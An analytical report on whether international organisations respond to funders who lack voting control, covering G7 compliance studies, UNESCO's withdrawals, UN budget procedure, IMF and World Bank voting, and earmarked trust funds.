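Kirton and two colleagues later defined "money mobilised" as new money promised at the summit, so the term doesn't describe who pays for an organisation. For example, the $1.3 billion that leaders promised for a new global health fund in 2001 counts as money mobilised, regardless of how much of the fund's budget each country supplied or how many votes each had on its board. Only two of the 42 promises came with new money, one scoring +0.75 and the other +0.25, which is too few to estimate even the effect that Kirton was looking for.

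The positive results are also less certain than they look. Kirton could test only seven of the eight features, because no promise had the eighth, a requirement that leaders report back. Even if none of the seven had any effect, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one would pass a test at the 90% confidence level, the level that priority placement reached.

Kirton's results for finance ministers are similarly fragile. He found that compliance was higher when the ministers had made the same commitment in the year before the summit or affirmed it in the year after. Repeating the commitment during the summit year appeared to lower compliance by 2.09 points, but the whole scale, from complete failure to full compliance, covers only 2 points. The model probably cannot reliably separate the effects of ministerial statements that tend to occur together.

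### The World Health Organization

The result of a second regression study seems to contradict the control hypothesis. In *Making G8 leaders deliver*, Kirton, Roudev and Sunderland (2007) examined 30 health promises and advised leaders to seek the support of the WHO, where each member state has one vote, as in most UN agencies.

Giving the WHO some responsibility for a promise raised compliance by an estimated 0.55 points, with a p-value of 0.06. A result at least this strong would occur about 6% of the time if this responsibility had no effect. A deadline of one year or less raised compliance by an estimated 0.65 points, with a p-value of 0.03.

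The WHO result depends on two promises. One, from 2000, concerned HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis and scored +1.00. The other, from 2005, concerned polio and scored +0.11. Their average is +0.56, compared with +0.45 for the other 28 promises, a difference of only 0.11. The estimate of 0.55 must therefore come mostly from the model's adjustments for other features, and two such different cases give little reason to trust it.

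Kirton and colleagues also found that compliance was slightly lower when leaders gave responsibility to other international bodies, such as the UN and its joint programme on HIV/AIDS. If both results are right, the voting rule cannot explain the difference, because states have equal votes in both the UN and the WHO. The researchers' explanation was that institutions focused entirely on health help more than those with wider responsibilities.

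Their one observation in favour of control was that compliance seemed higher when a health issue directly affected people in G8 countries, as the respiratory disease SARS did, or involved instruments that the G8 directly controlled. But they did not measure control of these instruments, so this is an interpretation of why some issues scored well.

The study also has better data on promises with money attached, since there were seven among the 30. Their compliance scores averaged +0.50, against +0.44 for the rest. Compliance didn't track the amount of money either. Leaders promised $500 million for health in 2003, when compliance with health promises averaged 80%, and $24 billion in 2005, when it averaged 24%, both on the older scale.

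### The record up to 2026

Researchers in the G7 Research Group published newer comparisons for the 2026 summit in Évian, France. The percentages appear to use the newer scale, on which partial compliance counts as 50%.

*G7 performance on climate change* (2026), in G7 France: The Évian Summit, reports that compliance with G7 climate promises averaged 74%, based on 103 assessments. Compliance averaged 79% for promises that referred to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the main UN climate treaty. Davies's *G7 performance on trade* (2026), in the same publication, put average compliance at 70% for 55 trade promises and 79% for those that referred to the WTO.

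Both results are the opposite of what we would expect under the control hypothesis, since the G7 has no weighted votes in either organisation. But the timing of the promises may explain them. The WTO opened only in 1995, so no earlier promise could refer to it, and Davies found that average compliance with trade promises rose from 52% for 1975 to 2003 to 78% for 2004 to 2024. The 79% for promises that refer to the WTO is almost the same as the later average. The UNFCCC dates from 1992, so the climate comparison could have the same problem, although compliance with early climate promises was not as low.

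Energy promises show the reverse pattern. Kokotsis found that compliance averaged 85% overall but 78% for promises that referred to outside agencies or institutions. She did not list the agencies. If they include the International Energy Agency, which gives larger oil consumers more votes, the lower score is hard to attribute to a lack of weighted votes. Compliance averaged 95% for promises that involved the private sector, and it reached 100% in years when energy ministers met or the leaders created formal intergovernmental energy bodies.

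Together, these comparisons do not favour bodies with weighted votes. But they are simple averages, given without the number of promises behind each one, and they do not account for how difficult the promises were. For example, a promise that cites the UNFCCC may repeat what governments had already agreed to do under that treaty.

### Promises about AI

G7 leaders have made promises about AI since 2018, and their compliance looks high at first. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, reported 74% compliance with promises on AI and quantum technology, and 91% with the AI, quantum and digital promises of the 2025 summit. He cited these figures as evidence that the G7 could govern the technology, shortly before its leaders were due to meet the heads of AI companies at Évian.

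The 74% covers more than AI. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* gives the same figure as the average for 22 assessed promises on all these subjects, including ordinary information technology. It is slightly below the G7's average of 78% for all subjects. It is also hard to reconcile with Scott's yearly results, which were 72% and 75% in the two lowest years and at least 83% in the other years she listed.

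The 91% is easier to check, because van Nieuwstadt and Goheen published the individual scores. It is the average score for six promises, only two of which were about AI. One was to sustain programmes that help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI, and the other was to adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains. Both scored 88%. Neither required anyone to make AI models safer or relied on an international body whose funding or votes could have affected the result.

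All these scores rate governments. A government could earn full marks for helping small firms buy AI tools while a developer in the same country released a model without testing it for dangerous capabilities. The scores are evidence that G7 members usually act on promises to promote AI, but not about whether developers follow safety rules.

### How to test the claim

A proper test would record each member's share of the budget and share of the votes in each international body. It would also need cases in which the two shares differ.

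| | Strong control rights | Weak control rights |
|---|---|---|
| Large payment | The United States in the IMF or the World Bank | A rich state in a UN agency with equal votes |
| Small payment | A state with a veto in the UN Security Council that pays little of the UN's budget | A small, poor state in the same UN agency |

Kokotsis's best results came from the top left of this table, where money and votes cannot be separated. Comparing the two cases on the right would show what money does when control is weak. The bottom left case shows what control can do without much money.

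The result to measure first is responsiveness, since Kirton's footnote is about whether the organisation responds. Researchers could collect requests that members made to each body, then have people who do not know the budget and vote shares judge how far the body did what each member asked. The basic model would be:

responsiveness = *a* + *b* × money share + *c* × vote share + *d* × (money share × vote share) + other factors.

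Here *b* is the effect of money for a member with no votes, and *c* is the effect of votes for a member that pays nothing. If Kirton's suggestion is right, *b* should be close to zero. If paying is a way of gaining influence, as Kokotsis's account implies, *b* should be positive. A positive *d* would mean that money has more effect when the payer also has votes.

The contribution-control gap, which is money share minus vote share, cannot replace the two separate shares. A model that used only the gap would assume that money and votes have equal and opposite effects, so it could not show that both make a body more responsive.

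Besides vote share, researchers would need to record vetoes, board seats and the majority each decision requires. They could combine vote shares and required majorities by counting the possible groups of members that would lose a vote without a given member but win with it.

A simple comparison could also reverse cause and effect. Members may cut their payments to a body because it ignored them, which would make generous payers look influential even if their money achieved nothing. Assessed contributions help here because an agreed formula sets them. When the formula changes, a member's payment can rise or fall while its vote stays the same. If money brings influence, the body should then treat that member's requests differently. Voluntary payments would need a separate analysis, since donors can choose to pay bodies that already agree with them.

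Researchers could then check whether a responsive body makes members more likely to keep their own promises. They would need to estimate what each government would have done anyway, as Downs and colleagues asked, and account for strong ministries and firm deadlines. Otherwise, compliance with easy promises on debt could again look like an effect of control.

Summit promises alone are probably too few to test the claim. The scores from the three summits Kirton examined had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.38. With that much variation, a study would need about 56 promises in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference. Only 21 of Kirton's 50 promises named any international organisation. Separating the effect of money from that of votes would take even more cases, and several promises that rely on the World Bank provide less information than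 the same number spread across different bodies. The records of governing bodies would be a better source, because members make requests there every year, including members that pay little and members that lose the vote.

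## What does the UNESCO dispute show about paying without control?

Kirton uses UNESCO as an example of payment without control. The United States left at the end of 1984 and the United Kingdom a year later, both complaining that it was badly run and too political. The record only partly supports Kirton. UNESCO's members often gave way to large payers on budgets and the wording of resolutions, but they were much less willing to give up political aims that most of them shared.

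### How large was the gap?

Each member has one vote in UNESCO's General Conference, which sets policy and approves the budget every two years. Between sessions, an Executive Board elected by the Conference supervises the work. In 1984 UNESCO had 161 members and 51 Board seats, according to *Improvements Needed In UNESCO's Management, Personnel, Financial, And Budgeting Practices* (1984), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The United States owed $86.2 million for 1984–85, a quarter of all assessed contributions, and had 0.6% of the Conference votes. Its contribution-control gap was therefore 25 − 0.6 = 24.4 percentage points.

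The gap shrinks if we count all of UNESCO's money. Besides $374.4 million in its regular budget, UNESCO expected $233.9 million from other UN agencies, development banks and voluntary contributions. The US assessment was 14.2% of the total. By 2025 the United States supplied about 8% of the whole budget, according to Euronews' *إسرائيل ترحب بالخطوة.. الولايات المتحدة تعلن انسحابها من منظمة اليونسكو* (2025).

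| Payer and budget | Share of money | Share of Conference votes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1984–85, assessed contributions | 25% | 0.6% | 24.4 |
| United States, 1984–85, assessment as a share of all funds | 14.2% | 0.6% | 13.6 |
| United Kingdom, 1984–85, assessed contributions | just under 5% | 0.6% | about 4 |
| United States, 2025, whole budget | about 8% | 0.5% | about 7.5 |

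Britain's small gap is a problem for Kirton's example. The Soviet Union paid 12% of the regular budget, according to Time's *UNESCO Farewell*. Its gap was at least 10 points, even if we count the separate votes of Ukraine and Byelorussia as Soviet. It still stayed, so a large gap does not by itself make a member leave.

The other members also had less control than their voting rights suggested. GAO found that the Director-General, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, personally approved promotions, contract extensions and grants to member states. External auditors repeated recommendations year after year, and the Executive Board did not check whether the secretariat had acted on them. Some of the people who were supposed to supervise M'Bow had received money from a fund he administered, including $17,800 for one Board member and more than $166,000 in travel expenses for Conference delegates.

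The secretariat had much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. More votes would have helped the United States only if it had also put more work into supervising the secretariat.

### What did the two governments want?

The American case appears in a set of declassified State Department papers, Hill's *IPC Meeting on UNESCO, November 9, 1984, 2:00 P.M* (1984). In a memo of December 1983, Assistant Secretary of State Gregory Newell made three main complaints:

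- UNESCO brought politics into almost every subject, including Israel, South Africa and disarmament.
- It was hostile to free markets and a free press. Newell particularly objected to the "New World Information and Communication Order", a plan for changing the international flow of news that he thought would help governments control the press.
- It spent too much. M'Bow had first proposed 9.7% programme growth for 1984–85, while the United States wanted none.

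Newell concluded that the United States could not change UNESCO substantially by remaining a member.

The same papers include a reply from the US National Commission for UNESCO, an advisory body created by Congress. The Commission described the 1983 General Conference as largely a success for the United States. Governments had withdrawn ten contentious resolutions and cut $10 million from the proposed budget. The US delegation had also defeated a proposed code of conduct for multinational companies and won all five committee elections it contested, which were held by secret ballot. The delegation failed to get deeper budget cuts or to stop the Conference from choosing Bulgaria to host its next session.

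The Commission wanted the United States to stay, so it had reason to emphasise these successes. Representative Jim Leach, who led opposition to the withdrawal in Congress, also said that the United States had "prevailed on every major issue", according to American Theatre's *U.S. Exits UNESCO* (1985). Stronger evidence comes from the administration's own officials. The State Department told Congress in February 1983 that UNESCO programmes generally served US interests well, and the head of the US delegation called that year's Conference one of the least politicised in recent memory.

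It is harder to tell whether money produced these results. The Commission credited strong leadership and good preparation. Foreign delegates told congressional staff that they worried more about losing American intellectual leadership than about losing a quarter of the budget, though delegates are unlikely to admit that they make concessions for money.

Newell's own comparison with other UN agencies also weakens the explanation based on votes. He wrote that the WHO, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and several others had accepted little or no programme growth. Those agencies also gave each member one vote, so the voting rule alone cannot explain why UNESCO was different.

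The Commission disputed the comparison. Citing UNESCO sources, it put recent budget increases at 12% for the WHO, 15% for the FAO and 2.5% for UNESCO. The two sides may have measured growth differently, but neither set of figures is evidence that equal voting made UNESCO uniquely unresponsive.

British demands were more modest. Timothy Raison, the responsible minister, told Parliament that he wanted better use of resources, less political content, more practical work and fewer theoretical studies. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of debates, he said M'Bow understood that British membership would be "in great doubt" without reform.

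### The year of notice

UNESCO's constitution had no procedure for leaving until members added one in 1954. *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO* (1985), a collection of official documents, reproduces the text, under which a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the member gives notice. US Secretary of State George Shultz gave notice on 28 December 1983, which left UNESCO a year and three days to respond.

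UNESCO responded to some of the complaints. In May 1984 the Executive Board formed a thirteen-member committee to examine Western criticism, according to EBSCO. The United Kingdom had a seat on it, and Raison told Parliament that it would bring concrete proposals to the Board's autumn session, according to Hansard. M'Bow filled the post of deputy, which had been vacant for nearly three years, and delegated some appointments. A working group he set up found duplicated activities in 57 of UNESCO's 186 subprogrammes, at a cost of $11.5 million over two years.

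Structural reform needed more time. Kroeger reported in *UNESCO Pullout Intent Is Reform* that Maarten Mourik, the Dutch ambassador to UNESCO, said it would take at least one session of the General Conference. The next regular session was not due until late 1985. According to *States urge U.S. to stay*, a Yugoslav member of the Board asked the United States to delay its departure until then, but the United States did not. Under the normal timetable, UNESCO could not have met the largest demands before the deadline, though it could have called an extraordinary session, as it had in 1982.

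Some members may also have doubted that any reform would be enough to prevent the withdrawal. Shultz wrote in December 1984 that sufficient reform would have changed the decision. But the National Commission reported that Newell saw "no conceivable way" for UNESCO to make the necessary changes. *Great Britain Out of UNESCO*, apparently a reader's letter in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the last US ambassador as saying that even perfect management "still would not be enough". Both reports come from critics of the withdrawal. If they are accurate, other members had little reason to make concessions, because a threat works only when conceding is likely to prevent it from being carried out.

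### Reform after the departures

The American departure put pressure on the remaining members. In March 1985, twelve main contributors, who supplied about 70% of the funds, warned that UNESCO might not survive unless it cut spending soon, according to NZPA-Reuter.

The United Kingdom had by then given notice that it would leave, but it could still change its mind. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that in June 1985 the French delegate helped persuade developing countries to hold back resolutions that would antagonise the United Kingdom and other Western members. UNESCO officials feared that Japan, West Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark would follow if the British left. The United Kingdom therefore had more leverage than its own contribution, less than 5% of the budget, could explain. It still left at the end of the year.

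That December, a panel Shultz had set up to monitor reform found that UNESCO had failed to take "any major step" that would justify reconsidering the US withdrawal, according to testimony published by the Heritage Foundation (1989). Federico Mayor replaced M'Bow in 1987. The State Department was still dissatisfied in 1990, complaining that 70% of spending went on the Paris bureaucracy and only 7% on fighting illiteracy, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. Mayor replied that the department had not taken full account of his recent reforms.

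*UNESCO* (1992), a report by the US auditors at GAO, found that the organization had improved, with closer supervision by the Executive Board, clearer priorities and staff appraisals based on merit, though controls over consultants were still weak. The number of regular employees fell about 19%, from 3,316 at the end of 1983 to 2,697 in July 1991, according to GAO's 1984 and 1992 reports.

The United Kingdom rejoined UNESCO in 1997 and the United States in 2003, when the US assessed share was 22%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *UNESCO Membership*. When the United States left, it urged UNESCO to reform its management and stop real budget growth. When it announced its return in 2002, it said UNESCO had made progress on reform, according to GAO's *Status of Reforms and Budgets* (2003).

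So UNESCO adopted many of the changes the United States wanted while the United States was paying no dues and had no vote. UNESCO may have done so partly in the hope of winning it back. But losing a quarter of its dues would have forced UNESCO to economise anyway, and the new Director-General and the end of the Cold War both made agreement easier.

### The UN budget dispute

In the UN itself, Congress directly demanded more voting power. Senator Nancy Kassebaum's 1985 amendment limited US payments to 20% of the assessed budgets of the UN and its specialised agencies until they weighted votes on budget matters by contribution. The US was assessed 25%, so this meant withholding a fifth of its dues.

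The General Assembly kept equal votes, which only an amendment to the UN Charter could have changed. But in December 1986 it adopted resolution 41/213, which gave members an earlier say over the size of the budget. The Secretary-General would propose an outline of total spending the year before proposing the budget. The Committee for Programme and Coordination, a smaller body that decided by consensus, would review the outline. The Assembly also urged its budget committee to seek the broadest possible agreement.

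Deciding budgets by consensus arguably gave the United States more power to block a budget than Congress had requested, because a single determined objector can delay a decision. The Charter requires a two-thirds majority for budget decisions, so blocking one takes more than a third of the votes. Weighted voting would have given the United States 25%, so it would still have needed an ally such as Japan, which paid about 11%.

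Deciding budgets by consensus does not give the United States a veto, however. In December 2007 the Assembly adopted its next budget by 142 votes to 1, with only the United States opposed. Other members can also use consensus to resist cuts that the United States wants.

In 1987 Congress accepted the new procedure in place of weighted voting, but the Assembly's concession did not secure reliable payment, and the United States still owed the UN large sums well into the 1990s. Still, this is the clearest case of money buying a form of control. The demand concerned procedure, and other members could meet much of it without giving up their votes or any particular programme.

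### Palestine and the later withdrawals

Disputes over Israel had cost UNESCO American money before. In 1974 UNESCO voted to withhold funds from Israel and exclude the country from its European group, and the United States then withheld its contribution for two years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UNESCO ponders a future without US; other nations seek reform from within*. In 1976, after the money had stopped, the General Conference partly reversed the decision by admitting Israel to the European group.

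US laws from 1990 and 1994 barred payments to any UN agency that admitted Palestine as a full member. When UNESCO's members voted in October 2011, they therefore knew that UNESCO stood to lose 22% of its assessed contributions. They admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions, and the Obama administration stopped paying. The automatic cut-off made the US threat highly credible, but it also left US diplomats little room to offer a compromise.

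Weighting votes by dues would probably have let the United States and its allies block Palestinian membership, even though the majority supported it. Admission required two-thirds of the votes cast for or against. The United States paid 22% of the budget and voted against, so supporters would have needed votes from members paying at least 44%. They would probably have fallen short, because Germany also voted against, and Japan and the United Kingdom abstained.

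In 2013 the United States lost its vote in the General Conference because it had not paid its dues. But it kept its seat on the Executive Board and won re-election in 2015, so payment was not the only reason other members wanted it there.

The first Trump administration took the United States out again at the end of 2018. When the United States returned in 2023, with Palestine still a member, it agreed to pay about $619 million in arrears, according to Euronews. Much of this was for years when it could not vote in the General Conference. By then China had become UNESCO's largest contributor, and the Biden administration wanted to counter China's influence.

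In July 2025 the United States announced its third withdrawal from UNESCO. The State Department objected to Palestine's admission and to UNESCO's focus on the UN Sustainable Development Goals, which it called a "globalist, ideological agenda", according to TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history*. The withdrawal is due to take effect on 31 December 2026, and under UNESCO's notice rule the United States remains a member until then. Director-General Audrey Azoulay said she had expected the decision and that UNESCO had prepared for it.

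### Which reading fits best?

Large payers without the votes to match do not always lose, although the 2011 vote fits the view that money without votes brings no influence. At the 1983 Conference, the United States had one vote in 161 but won budget cuts and changes to resolutions. The General Assembly also changed its budget procedure while Congress was limiting payments. Money may not have caused every concession in 1983.

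Another reading is that a threat to withhold money works until the payer carries it out. The best evidence is from June 1985, when developing countries held back resolutions so that the United Kingdom would stay in UNESCO. The timing of other cases doesn't fit this reading. UNESCO readmitted Israel to a regional group after the United States had stopped paying, and it made its main management reforms after both countries had left. In 2011 a threat that everyone understood failed before the United States carried it out. Carrying out a threat can still put pressure on a body if the payer might come back, although the payer's rivals may gain influence in the meantime.

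The last reading is that the quarrel was over aims that votes would not have settled. Other members have also left over aims. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia walked out in 1952–53, with Poland accusing UNESCO of becoming "a docile instrument of the cold war". South Africa left over UNESCO's publications on race, and Portugal left after resolutions on its colonies. None of them was a major payer, so they cannot have left because of a large gap between what they paid and what they controlled. A quarrel over aims also helps to explain why the Soviet Union stayed, since it agreed with the majority more often than the United States did.

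This reading fits the most episodes, but it overstates what votes could have achieved. More votes could have let the United States block Palestine's admission, but they could not have made UNESCO's other members share its views on Israel, the press or development, which were largely what Newell complained about. Money worked better when the United States asked for things that other members could easily concede, such as a smaller budget or a change in procedure.

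We cannot tell from UNESCO's history how often payment without control leads to a breakdown. Kirton chose it as an example of a relationship that had already broken down, and the United States is the main payer in nearly every episode. The United States was also a superpower with leading universities and scientists, so we cannot tell how much of its influence came from its money. It also had a single vote and paid a similar share of the dues at the WHO and the FAO, but it stayed in both throughout the 1980s.

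## How do funders steer a body with votes, and how without them?

In UNESCO each member has one vote, however much it pays. The IMF and the World Bank give more votes to members with larger financial stakes, and their loans go disproportionately to countries with close ties to the G7. Rich states that lack such votes can restrict how a body uses their money. This is the main challenge to Kirton's suggestion that a body will be unresponsive if its funders lack managerial control, because a donor can pay for a particular programme and get it without winning a vote. Donors have found it much harder to change a body's general rules this way.

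### How votes follow money

Each IMF member has a quota, which determines most of its votes and how much money it must make available. World Bank members similarly get most of their votes from the shares they buy in the Bank's capital. The United States has about 16.5% of the IMF's votes. The most important IMF decisions, such as changes to the quotas, need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them alone.

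In *The Global Democratic Deficit*, Druschke and Nievas (2026) compiled data on who pays, who votes and who receives money in more than 60 international organisations since 1920. They found that high-income countries hold about 70% of the IMF's votes and the G7 about 41%. The G7 therefore needs allies with only about 10% of the votes to reach a simple majority.

They also estimated that 1% of the IMF's votes costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much, relative to GDP, as it costs the richest fifth. The gap mainly reflects how much smaller poor countries' economies are, not a discount for rich countries. If 1% of the votes cost every country $5 billion, that would be 0.25% of GDP for a $2 trillion economy and 10% for a $50 billion economy, a 40-fold difference at the same price. The estimate helps explain why poor countries cannot catch up by paying more. They would also need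 other members to agree to change the quotas.

A common defence of weighted votes is that members who contribute more should have more control. Druschke and Nievas objected that citizens in national democracies have equal votes even though they pay different amounts of tax. They argued that weighted votes benefit large economies twice, because these economies give up a smaller share of their income for each vote and can then use their votes to send money to the partners they prefer.

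### Does lending favour the large shareholders' partners?

To test this, Druschke and Nievas counted the cooperation agreements that each developing country had with G7 members over a five-year period. They called a country "aligned" if it was in the top quarter that year, then calculated how much of each institution's money went to aligned countries. Their World Bank figures below are for the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the part of the Bank that lends mainly to middle-income countries.

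| | IBRD | IMF |
|---|---|---|
| Share of funds going to G7-aligned countries | about 70% | 67% |
| Those countries' share of developing-country population | 52% | 6% |
| Those countries' share of developing-country GDP | 48% | 3% |

The population shares presumably differ because they count only the aligned countries that borrowed from each institution. At the IBRD, aligned countries' share of lending was about 1.3 times their share of population, a fairly modest difference. At the IMF, it was about 11 times. But the IMF lends to countries in financial trouble, and a few very large loans can account for much of its lending, so population is a poor guide to how a neutral lender would distribute its loans.

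At the UN, only about 20% of funds went to aligned countries, close to their share of population and GDP. Druschke and Nievas saw this as evidence that equal votes make it harder for powerful states to direct money to their partners. However, for the UN they measured alignment with the five permanent members of the Security Council instead of the G7. Unlike the G7, the permanent members include China and Russia and exclude Canada, Germany, Italy and Japan, so a country with close ties to Germany and Japan could count as aligned in the World Bank figures but not in the UN ones.

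The institutions also do different work. The IBRD needs borrowers that can repay, and such countries may sign more agreements with rich economies for commercial reasons. Much UN money goes to responding to wars and disasters. Using the same group of powerful states for every institution would make the comparison fairer but would not remove this difference.

Lending might also cause alignment, if governments sign agreements because they hope for loans. To reduce this problem, Druschke and Nievas followed the same countries over time and examined what happened when an election brought in a new government. The link between alignment and lending remained, and also appeared when they measured alignment by defence alliances or trade agreements. A new government could still attract loans because IMF staff approve of its economic policies. Druschke and Nievas described the results as systematic patterns,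 not strictly causal effects.

Their findings fit earlier research on informal influence. *Trust funds as a lever of influence at international development organizations* (Reinsberg, 2017) reviewed studies of the IMF, the World Bank and regional development banks. These studies found that countries with close political ties to the United States received favourable treatment. Reinsberg added that researchers still knew little about how this influence worked.

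### Is it votes, money or anticipation?

A large shareholder could get its way by voting on the executive board, by threatening to pay less, or by doing nothing, because staff already know what it wants. These three routes are hard to tell apart in the IMF and the World Bank because votes and financial stakes rise together, as they did in Kokotsis's results on debt, and staff have most reason to anticipate the wishes of the members with the most votes and money.

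According to Reinsberg, in the 1990s the United States used its contributions to the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that helps the poorest countries, to influence the policies of another part, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD). The United States already had the largest vote in the IBRD, but it evidently did not find that vote sufficient.

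Events in Argentina in 2025 are harder to interpret. President Javier Milei's party lost a local election in Buenos Aires on 7 September, and financial markets reacted badly. On 22 September the US Treasury secretary called Argentina an important strategic partner. The next day President Trump expressed his support, and the World Bank announced that it would speed up its help for Argentina. The head of the IMF made a supportive statement soon afterwards. Druschke and Nievas, who recount these events, call them anecdotal. The World Bank and the IMF may have anticipated what Washington wanted, or US officials may have asked them privately. The two institutions may also have thought that Argentina needed help quickly because its markets were falling.

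Powerful states may have more influence than their formal votes give them. Reinsberg cites the political scientist Randall Stone, who argued that such states often accept limits on their formal power because they expect informal influence later. Rich states can afford large delegations that follow a body's daily work, while officials from small states must divide their attention among many duties. A large delegation keeps its government better informed and so, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, gives it more real authority, even if its share of the votes stays the same.

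Governments can also gain information and influence through people inside the secretariat. Some lend a body their own experts, who then report back. Research that Reinsberg reviewed found that governments set up "shadow bureaucracies" to monitor an organisation's work on issues they care about. It also found that powerful states tend to prefer weak secretariats when they design a new body, while less powerful states prefer strong ones. A possible reason is that powerful states expect to influence daily work themselves, while other states hope a strong secretariat will protect them.

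### Earmarks as a substitute for votes

Graham and Alexandria Serdaru (2020) argued in *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, a study of climate finance, that earmarks, which let each donor direct its own contribution, can take the place of weighted votes. Rich states want some control over the money they contribute. If a body's votes are weighted in their favour, they can pool their money and still expect to influence how the body spends it. If votes are equal, a majority of poorer states could spend pooled money on things the donors do not want, so rich states seek funding rules that allow earmarks. Poorer states may accept these rules because the alternative is less money.

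This argument changes how we should read Kirton's footnote, whose example, UNESCO, concerned dues paid into a common budget. A donor that dislikes how members spend such a budget can instead offer earmarked money under a contract that gives it some control without votes. Measured by the contribution-control gap, this donor would still appear to pay a lot and control little.

If earmarks are a substitute for votes, donors should use them most where they have few votes. The broad pattern fits this prediction. Graham reports that donors earmarked 61% of the UN system's money in 2021 and nearly 80% of contributions to its development work. Trust funds, which hold earmarked money, are a relatively small part of the World Bank's operations. But the Bank is mainly a lender and has more financial independence than most UN agencies, so its voting rule may not explain the difference.

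Comparing donors within the World Bank is more informative, because they all deal with the same institution. Reinsberg interviewed 75 donor representatives and Bank staff in 2013 and found that medium-sized donors sought more influence through trust funds than large ones did. The US member of the Bank's executive board doubted that the US government used trust funds to steer the Bank, and pointed out that the largest shareholder had other means of influence. Australia and the Nordic countries, which have far fewer votes, were more interested in using trust funds this way. But one experienced official called the United States the worst abuser of trust funds for foreign policy purposes.

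Small donors also have a practical reason to use earmarks. Threatening to stop paying would give them little influence over the Bank as a whole, because it could easily do without their money. But offering extra money for a new subject can persuade staff to work on it.

#### Climate funds and other new bodies

Donors can also direct their money by creating a separate fund. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), for example, pays the World Bank and other organisations to carry out environmental projects. According to Reinsberg, donors wanted the GEF to be separate from the World Bank because the Bank had a bad environmental record and they feared it would use the new money to expand its own lending.

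Once the GEF existed, donors could use it to put demands on the Bank. A GEF secretariat official told Reinsberg that donors had used the GEF's governing council to push for stricter financial and social standards than the Bank's own. Organisations that wanted GEF money then had a reason to meet those standards. The same official speculated that similar motives might lie behind the Green Climate Fund, which is newer and even more independent of the Bank.

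The GEF only partly supports the idea that donors seek other forms of control when they lack votes. Rich states already had most of the votes at the World Bank and still wanted a separate fund. A majority may not help a group of states much if they disagree with each other or cannot supervise how the staff carry out their decisions.

Donors had been unable to control the World Health Organization (WHO) on key policies. Research cited by Reinsberg suggests that they set up a separate body, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, as a way to influence it. WHO members have equal votes, but donor countries hold a majority of the votes on the boards of global funds like this one. By paying for a new body, the donors gained voting power they lacked at the WHO.

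### How UN rules came to allow earmarks

The UN did not originally let donors choose how it spent their money. Graham recounts that it expanded its technical help for poor countries through two voluntarily funded programmes, the Expanded Program on Technical Assistance and the Special Fund. Donors had more influence than they did under compulsory dues, because they could decide whether to pay and how much. But the rules of both programmes prohibited earmarks, so multilateral bodies still decided how to divide the money.

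In the 1960s the Netherlands, Sweden and other donors offered the UN money earmarked for specific purposes, in addition to their ordinary contributions, and the UN changed its rules to accept it. In the mid-1960s, for example, the Netherlands and others paid for special industrial services through the UN Development Programme. Graham argues that these donors wanted to help the UN do more and did not intend to take control of its spending away from its governing bodies.

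The same rules had a different effect about 40 years later, when earmarked money became dominant. Graham argues that donors were by then using it in place of unrestricted money, partly to limit what the UN did. An open proposal to let individual donors decide how the UN spends most of its money would probably have failed, but small rule changes that brought in extra money met much less opposition.

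In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) calculate that the earmarked share of donor funding for these organisations rose from almost nothing in 1990 to about half in 2020. They explain that the end of the Cold War left donors freer to pursue their own aid policies, and that donors' aims became more varied as they took on subjects such as human rights, migration and climate change. Parliaments and auditors at home also wanted to know what each contribution had achieved, which is impossible to trace when a body pools everyone's money.

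They disagree with Graham about what earmarked money replaced. In their figures, core funding stayed roughly stable while earmarked funding grew, so most earmarked money was additional. Both accounts could be partly right, because we cannot tell from stable core funding what donors would have done if the rules had still prohibited earmarks. They might have increased their core contributions or spent the money through their own aid agencies. Reinsberg cites a statistical analysis that found no evidence that earmarked aid slowed the growth of core contributions, which favours the view that most earmarked aid was additional.

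### What trust funds can change at the World Bank

Reinsberg chose the World Bank as a difficult test of donor influence because it depends less on trust funds than many other bodies do, and its own staff develop many of the initiatives that the funds support. If donors could steer the Bank with earmarked money, they could probably steer a poorer organisation more easily. His interviewees said that donors' success varied with what they were trying to change.

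| What donors wanted to change | What interviewees reported |
|---|---|
| The themes the Bank works on | Donors often succeeded, especially with new subjects |
| The choice of individual projects | Some influence, mainly in single-donor or specialised funds |
| Research and reports | Some donors asked to approve or comment on work before publication |
| The Bank's operating rules | Donors could not use trust funds to get around them |

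Donors had the most influence when they negotiated the purpose of a new fund. The Nordic countries wanted the Bank to work on human rights, so they set up a trust fund for it, which the executive board eventually approved. Other donors used a fund to promote "results-based management", running programmes according to measured results. A manager told Reinsberg that this had since become a normal part of the Bank's work. The Netherlands had used its own programme with the Bank for similar purposes and ended it in the 2012 financial year, arguing that the programme had achieved its aims.

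In these cases, funders influenced more than a single project, since the Bank kept working in the new way. But results-based management probably spread because other members and the Bank's managers also found it useful. A legal adviser at the Bank told Reinsberg that trust funds were a very hard way to influence the Bank's policy agenda. The adviser may have been thinking of policies that other members opposed.

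Once a fund was running, donors had less formal control. Under World Bank rules, a donor cannot earmark its contribution to a fund that several donors share. In practice, though, some donors listed the countries they wanted to help, and the staff tried to accommodate them. A few donors could review project proposals, mostly in funds they paid for alone.

The Bank was firmer about its operating rules. It could not accept US money that required programmes to follow a particular approach to preventing HIV, because the requirement conflicted with its own policies. Other donors wanted trust funds to buy from companies in their own countries, which the Bank also refused. The only exception was a staffing programme in which a donor could pay for a post and have the Bank fill it with one of the donor's nationals.

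#### Research and reports

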